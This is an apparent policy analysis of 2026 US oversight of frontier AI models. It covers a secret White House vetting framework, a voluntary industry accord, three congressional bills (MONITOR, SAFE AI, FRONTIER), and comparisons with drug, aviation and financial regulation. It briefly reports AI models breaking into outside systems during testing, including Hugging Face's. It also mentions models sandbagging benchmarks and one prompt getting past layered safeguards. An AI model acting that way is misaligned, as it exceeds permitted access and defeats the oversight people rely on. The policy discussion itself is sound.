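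In their letter, the senators asked the administration nine questions, including what standards it used, what legal powers it relied on, and how a company could see the evidence, respond to it and appeal. They wanted Congress to settle these matters by law, and several members have since proposed bills.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House also said it had finished the framework Trump ordered in June, but it would not release the text. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government had classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. The public knew little about the framework beyond the preview of up to 30 days.

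Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, add that these models are cheaper but not yet as capable as the best American ones.

The exemption makes some sense, because the most capable models pose the greatest new danger and a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review. But no government can recall an open model such as R1. If open models keep improving, they will gain abilities that the government now reviews in closed models.

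The secrecy drew objections from left and right. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump on September 9 to publish the framework's text. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can prepare for them better than a smaller rival that has to guess what they are.

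The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the undisclosed framework, Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages with almost everything of interest blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

The testers' independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that by November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A technical body that answers to the president's staff will find it harder to deliver an unwelcome result.

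### A "morally binding" accord

On September 29, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough power to keep models from breaking into other systems. They also agreed to outside assessments and to reviews by an independent committee of the board. The government announced no way to enforce these commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but still opposed legislation. Meta's head, Zuckerberg,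 called the accord a start.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31, each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, with no penalty for missing the deadline, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

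Outside auditors could find problems that a company has missed or prefers not to see. But the company hires them, so they have divided loyalties, much as Boeing's in-house reviewers did. Nothing announced so far lets an auditor stop a release.

### How the process compares with a drug review

| Feature | FDA review of a new drug | US review of AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | "Substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies | None; the cyber thresholds are secret |
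| Record of evidence | The company files the results of all its trials | Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence against Fable 5 |
| Reasons | The FDA tells the company what its application lacks | The directive of June 12 gave no details |
| Deadline | Usually about eight or twelve months in all | Up to 30 days for early access; none for lifting a restriction |
| Appeal | A hearing at the agency, then the courts | The June order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court |

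The AI process was far quicker than a drug-style review, which is a large advantage for products that rivals overtake within months. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to public release in 13 days, and Fable 5 was back in under three weeks.

The review's weakness was that a company could not know what it had to prove. Frances Kelsey delayed thalidomide's approval without proof that the drug was harmful, but she told its maker in letters which evidence was missing. Anthropic let the US government test Fable's safeguards before the launch but still had no warning of what would get the model withdrawn.

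In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that this is worse than a formal approval law. Cato dislikes such laws because it expects an AI regulator to serve the companies it oversees, punish those out of political favour and leave everyone unsure of the rules. But Londoño points out that an agency acting under a statute must give public reasons, hear criticism and appeals, and stay within the powers Congress gave it. None of these limits applied to the White House’s power to block a model. Londoño calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and wants Congress to replace it with a narrow law about significant risks.

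The argument about the missing safeguards is persuasive, but it probably overstates what a statute can do. The FDA operates under a statute, and critics still suspected it of giving faster reviews to drug companies that had met Trump's demands on prices. A written standard and a right of appeal make favouritism easier to expose, but do not prevent it. Londoño also says that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic's case supports a different worry, because the company had taken part in testing and lost its model anyway.

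Cato viewed the September accord more favorably. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions open.

The government's case for acting quickly and in secret is based on what the models can do. Officials worry that foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could use them to find and exploit flaws in software, according to DW. An attacker needs only a few days with a dangerous model, so a hearing that takes months would come too late. Early access also gives agencies time to look for such dangers before the public and hostile governments can use the model.

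The government has good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid review, and a detailed list of what worries the NSA would be useful to an enemy. Neither reason applies to the framework, which the government did not classify. The government could publish who decides, how long a decision may take and how a company can challenge it without revealing any test questions.

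The government can also give its reasons when it acts urgently. Under the 1962 drug law, the government can suspend an approved medicine at once if it poses an imminent danger, but must then promptly offer the company a hearing. A similar rule for AI would have let the government stop Fable 5 on the same Friday evening, but required it to show Anthropic the evidence soon afterwards, in private if necessary.

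## The MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills, and the case against approval

The US government stopped Fable 5 with export controls because no law gave it direct power to block an AI model. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would give it this power, but none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers wait for approval before releasing a model, as drug makers must before selling a drug.

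Congress had been slow to get this far. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a framework in 2023 that came to nothing. In 2025 they proposed a bill that would require advanced AI to go through a federal safety evaluation before its developer could sell it, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A year later they were still pressing for a vote, Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House committees passed eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

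*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups objected to that trade-off in a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026). They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to check every developer, and states to keep the right to pass stricter rules. All three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

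### MONITOR: approval before release

In September Schiff wrote that one of the most promising suggestions was to put "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His office announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to audit AI developers, would carry out the evaluations.

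Hashim and colleagues call this a licensing regime, though the permission covers a model and not just a company. They also think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But in July a White House official said that OpenAI needed no permission to release GPT-5.6, whereas under MONITOR it would. OpenAI could normally challenge a refusal in court, as companies can with other agency decisions.

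### SAFE AI: government testers inside the company

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a draft text on December 2, as Targeted News Service reported. Maloy is a Republican, which makes the act the only one of the three bills with support from both parties. In a press release about the outline from Jacobs's office (2026), Maloy says that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a model goes into wide use.

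Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the public or the companies' own staff could use it. The model would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

Testing before internal use would fill a gap in most of the rules discussed so far. It might not have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during testing, but an evaluator on site could have asked whether the test computers had internet access.

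SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models entered in July, is an example. Like other liability rules, this one does little for a victim who cannot trace the attack or whose losses exceed what the developer can pay.

The bill's most unusual power has no equivalent in drug law, since the FDA can refuse a drug but cannot order a company to discover drugs more slowly. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, could require AI companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

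The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later, in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

### FRONTIER: July and December

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill was the core of their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which had come out seven weeks earlier. Larger developers would have had more duties under the bill.

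The July bill split the checking of the largest developers between two private bodies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill. A verification organisation would judge whether a developer's safety framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk, and an auditor would certify that the developer followed it. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can take over a company's network. The verification organisation would judge whether those safeguards were sufficient, and the auditor would check whether the developer had installed them. California's SB 53 doesn't require anyone to judge whether a framework is good enough, so a developer there can comply with a weak one. The Commerce Department would have intervened only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

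The FRONTIER Act's July text, from Lori Trahan's office (2026), uses the same threshold for a catastrophe as California. But *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the same office, counts loss of control as a reportable incident without requiring, as California does, that somebody is hurt. On that reading, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

A new under secretary of commerce would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing the verification organisations. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for creating this official in a single line of its definitions, even though most of the rest of the bill depends on the position.

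The July bill also aimed to replace differing state laws with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The earlier draft had the same aim. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

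Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act drops that approach and leaves stronger state laws in force. It still relies on verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

### How the bills compare with drug law

| Question | Drug law | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Revised FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company wait for approval? | Yes | Yes | It must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release | No, but the government can block a dangerous model |
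| Who evaluates the product? | The company runs the trials and the FDA judges them | Verification organisations | Government evaluators | Verification organisations |
| Who sponsors it? | Already law | A Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat |

The bills are stricter than drug law in one respect. A drug company runs its own trials, but all three bills put someone other than the developer in charge of at least part of the evaluation. But the bills are much narrower, because they cover only the most advanced models, while every new drug needs approval.

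The three bills differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear. In 1961 Frances Kelsey had doubts about thalidomide but no proof that it harmed a foetus. An official with similar doubts about a model could withhold approval under MONITOR, but under FRONTIER would have to make a case that the model was dangerous. SAFE AI falls in between, because a company would have to meet the standards but the secretary would have to act to stop a model that met them.

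The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills, because any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapses. Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump opposed AI legislation as recently as September, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Aviation as the model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used aviation rather than medicine as his precedent in the June 2026 essay "Policy on the AI Exponential". Anthropic has also proposed a bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model.

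One clear advantage of aviation as a model is that engineers know before they build an airliner what they will have to prove about it. A failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could show that by flying, because by the rule of three it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 800 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day.

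Engineers calculate the risk of systems failing together. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Boeing's first version of MCAS relied on one sensor, so it lacked this protection.

This reasoning is hard to transfer to AI. A developer can also put several safeguards on a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and adding a separate filter. But the safeguards are not independent if one prompt can get past both, and people will look for that prompt. No one knows how often a model's internal components fail, either. Aviation's way of learning from accidents transfers more easily. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not certify aircraft, so it has less reason than the FAA to defend an earlier approval. An AI regulator that had approved a model would likewise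 be a poor choice to investigate what the model did afterwards.

### FINRA and the private verifiers

Nearly every American brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit regulator funded mainly by its members' fees and penalties. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

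A body like FINRA for AI could pay industry salaries and rewrite its tests without waiting for Congress. But FINRA has thousands of members, and there are only about five frontier developers. A body with so few members would find it hard to be tough on any of them.

Even a self-regulatory body with many members can fail to police them. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police those dealers, and the SEC concluded in 1996 that it had failed to.

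Verification organisations are a different kind of private regulator, because several would compete for the work. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says the government should not simply pay CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet." A few small groups such as METR do the best independent work, with whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing would give them a market, which would attract money and talent. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, makes a related argument in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He says perfect rules would only become rigid, and prefers competing verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes.

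Competition could also make the verifiers worse, because if developers choose and pay them, the most lenient one may win the most business. Boeing's in-house reviewers had a similar conflict of interest. There is good experimental evidence on how to reduce such conflicts. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues published a randomised trial in 2013 that instead assigned auditors to some factories by lottery. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

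An AI law could copy all of this, but it would be harder with five developers and a handful of qualified verifiers. A lottery among three firms that all hope for repeat business does little to make them independent of their clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with so few developers, government testing could be both faster and more independent. That favours SAFE's approach, provided the government can hire the testers.

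### A year's review for a two-month product

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued at the G20 in September 2026 that a review as long as a drug's makes no sense for AI, because developers replace their models about every two months. With a twelve-month review, the public would always be using a model six generations old. People would lose the benefits of newer models during the review, including protective ones such as Mythos Preview's help in finding software flaws.

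Sacks is right about a review of that length, but approval doesn't have to take that long. Drug trials are slow mainly because researchers have to wait for patients to get better, get worse or die. A model can answer a million test questions in an afternoon, and SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in 18 days. The UK AISI estimated in February that cyber abilities double every 4.7 months. At that rate, the newest models would be about 16 percent more capable at cyber tasks than the public's after a 30-day review, and nearly six times as capable after a year-long one.

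A fast review also harms companies less than it seems to. If all of them have to wait a month, none loses ground to the others, and each model still has its two months as the newest on sale. A company loses ground when a competitor does not have to wait.

A 30-day review can only produce evidence that takes 30 days or less to collect, which rules out anything like Active Site's trial of laboratory novices. For most releases, an AI approval system has to give up either speed or the kind of evidence that makes drug approval worth copying.

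This objection applies mainly to MONITOR, because a shortage of staff at its regulator would delay models, while under FRONTIER models would still go on sale. MONITOR would therefore need a deadline, and Congress would have to choose what happens when the deadline passes. Automatic approval, as in the drug law of 1938, would turn the system back into notification. MONITOR would also need a way to approve updates in advance, as the FDA does with change control plans, or every small correction would have to wait for approval.

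SAFE's government testers could also slow releases, although they could start work while the company was still training the model. Some of SAFE's supporters see benefits as well as drawbacks in delay. A power to limit how fast capabilities grow is only worth having if they are growing too fast. Sacks and those supporters disagree about whether they are, and faster reviews will not settle that disagreement.

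### Who would control the regulator?

A company that already has approval benefits when its rivals cannot get it. The best historical example, also from aviation, is the Civil Aeronautics Board. Until 1978 an airline needed the board's permission to fly between states, and had to show that the public needed the service. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the business and granted none of them.

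Air travel became cheaper after Congress ended the board's control over routes and fares. Congress kept the FAA's safety certification. An official deciding whether the public needs another airline will hear from the existing ones that it does not, while an official checking whether an aircraft's emergency lights last ten minutes has much less room to do anyone a favour. An AI law could limit the danger of favouritism by requiring the regulator to approve any model that meets the standard, even if several good ones are already on sale. But the regulator could not then consider whether a risky new model adds enough to justify the risk.

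Small companies also worry about the cost of compliance. All three bills concern advanced models, and a company that can afford to train one can afford a review. But the cost becomes a more serious concern as training gets cheaper and a fixed threshold starts to cover smaller firms.

Political misuse is the harder problem. MONITOR would give officials leverage over every release, which a president could use to ask for favours. FRONTIER and SAFE seem safer because the government would have to justify each block, but companies usually respond to a power like this even when officials don't use it, as OpenAI's caution with GPT-5.6 suggests. Under any of the three bills, a company would therefore need the protections that were missing in June, such as a published standard and a quick appeal.

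### Is a model speech?

China's approval process for chatbots is largely political censorship. An American agency with the power to keep chatbots off the market might one day use that power for political censorship too. The First Amendment exists largely to prevent such censorship, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards.

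Maryland made cinema owners submit films to a board of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that the censor in such a system must prove that a film is not protected speech, decide quickly, and go to court to stop a showing. Drug approval fits these rules badly, because the company carries the burden of proof and has to wait. If releasing a model counts as speech in the way that showing a film does, MONITOR is probably unconstitutional because it copies drug approval.

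There are good reasons to think it does not count that way. When a program breaks into a hospital's computers, that is an action rather than an opinion, and courts have already allowed the government to regulate what code does. The Supreme Court has also been more willing to accept permit requirements that have nothing to do with content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it let a city require permits for large events in its parks, as long as officials had clear standards that a court could check. A test of whether a model can take over a network looks more like the park permit, while a test of whether it explains how to culture a virus is closer to the film, because the agency objects to the information itself.

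The law here is unsettled, so a cautious drafter would limit the regulator to a short list of physical and digital dangers, forbid it to consider opinions, and set a deadline. SAFE and FRONTIER carry less constitutional risk because the government would have to justify stopping a particular model, but some risk remains because an order forbidding a publication is a classic prior restraint.

### Models from abroad

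None of the bills could reach a Chinese company that posts a model online for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with R1. If American developers have to wait for approval and foreign ones do not, users may move to the foreign models, which would leave the United States with less safety and a smaller industry. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could do the exploit task that had led to Fable's withdrawal.

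The objection is strong against any hope that approval could permanently keep a dangerous ability out of the world, but weaker against using approval to delay its spread. As long as the most capable models come from a few American companies, delaying their release gives defenders a chance to repair software before everyone has the ability to attack it. Project Glasswing worked this way, although the slow patching that followed shows that a delay helps only to the extent that defenders use it.

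The argument for approval is stronger when an American developer wants to publish its model's weights than when it keeps the model closed. Nobody can recall published copies, so an emergency order under SAFE or FRONTIER would help only if it came before publication. The same developer can reasonably complain that its foreign competitors face no such check. All three bills have this problem, but MONITOR would put American companies at the greatest disadvantage because they would have to wait even when nobody suspected anything was wrong.

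### No agreed measure of "safe"

An approval law needs a pass mark. The Washington Examiner article favours regulation but says researchers still can't tell when they have tested a system enough to call it safe. Carpenter and Ezell raised the same doubt in 2024. The problem is most serious for MONITOR, whose regulator would have to decide on every advanced model.

Congress did not define a proper drug trial in 1962 either, and the FDA took most of a decade to do so. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because the randomised trial already existed and the law just had to make companies use it. AI testers have a comparable method for cyberattacks, but not for models that act against their developers' intentions.

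A relative standard can help a regulator, which might approve a model that is no more dangerous than those already on sale and demand much more evidence for one that can do something new. Testers would only need to rank models by risk, which is easier than measuring the risk itself. The standard fails if the models on sale are already too dangerous, or if a long series of small increases in risk adds up to a large one.

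SAFE would face the same difficulty because it depends on standards that the government has yet to write. The revised FRONTIER Act avoids the difficulty by setting no standards. That may be wise while the science is young, but it leaves the verification organisations to decide what the standards should be, and they do not know either. An official who wants to block a dangerous model will still have to explain what "dangerous" means.

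CAISI's funding may matter more than the wording. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that requiring models to pass through CAISI is effective only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every release. In June 2026 its appropriation was $15 million a year, and the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office. A drug company may spend $100 million or more on one main trial.
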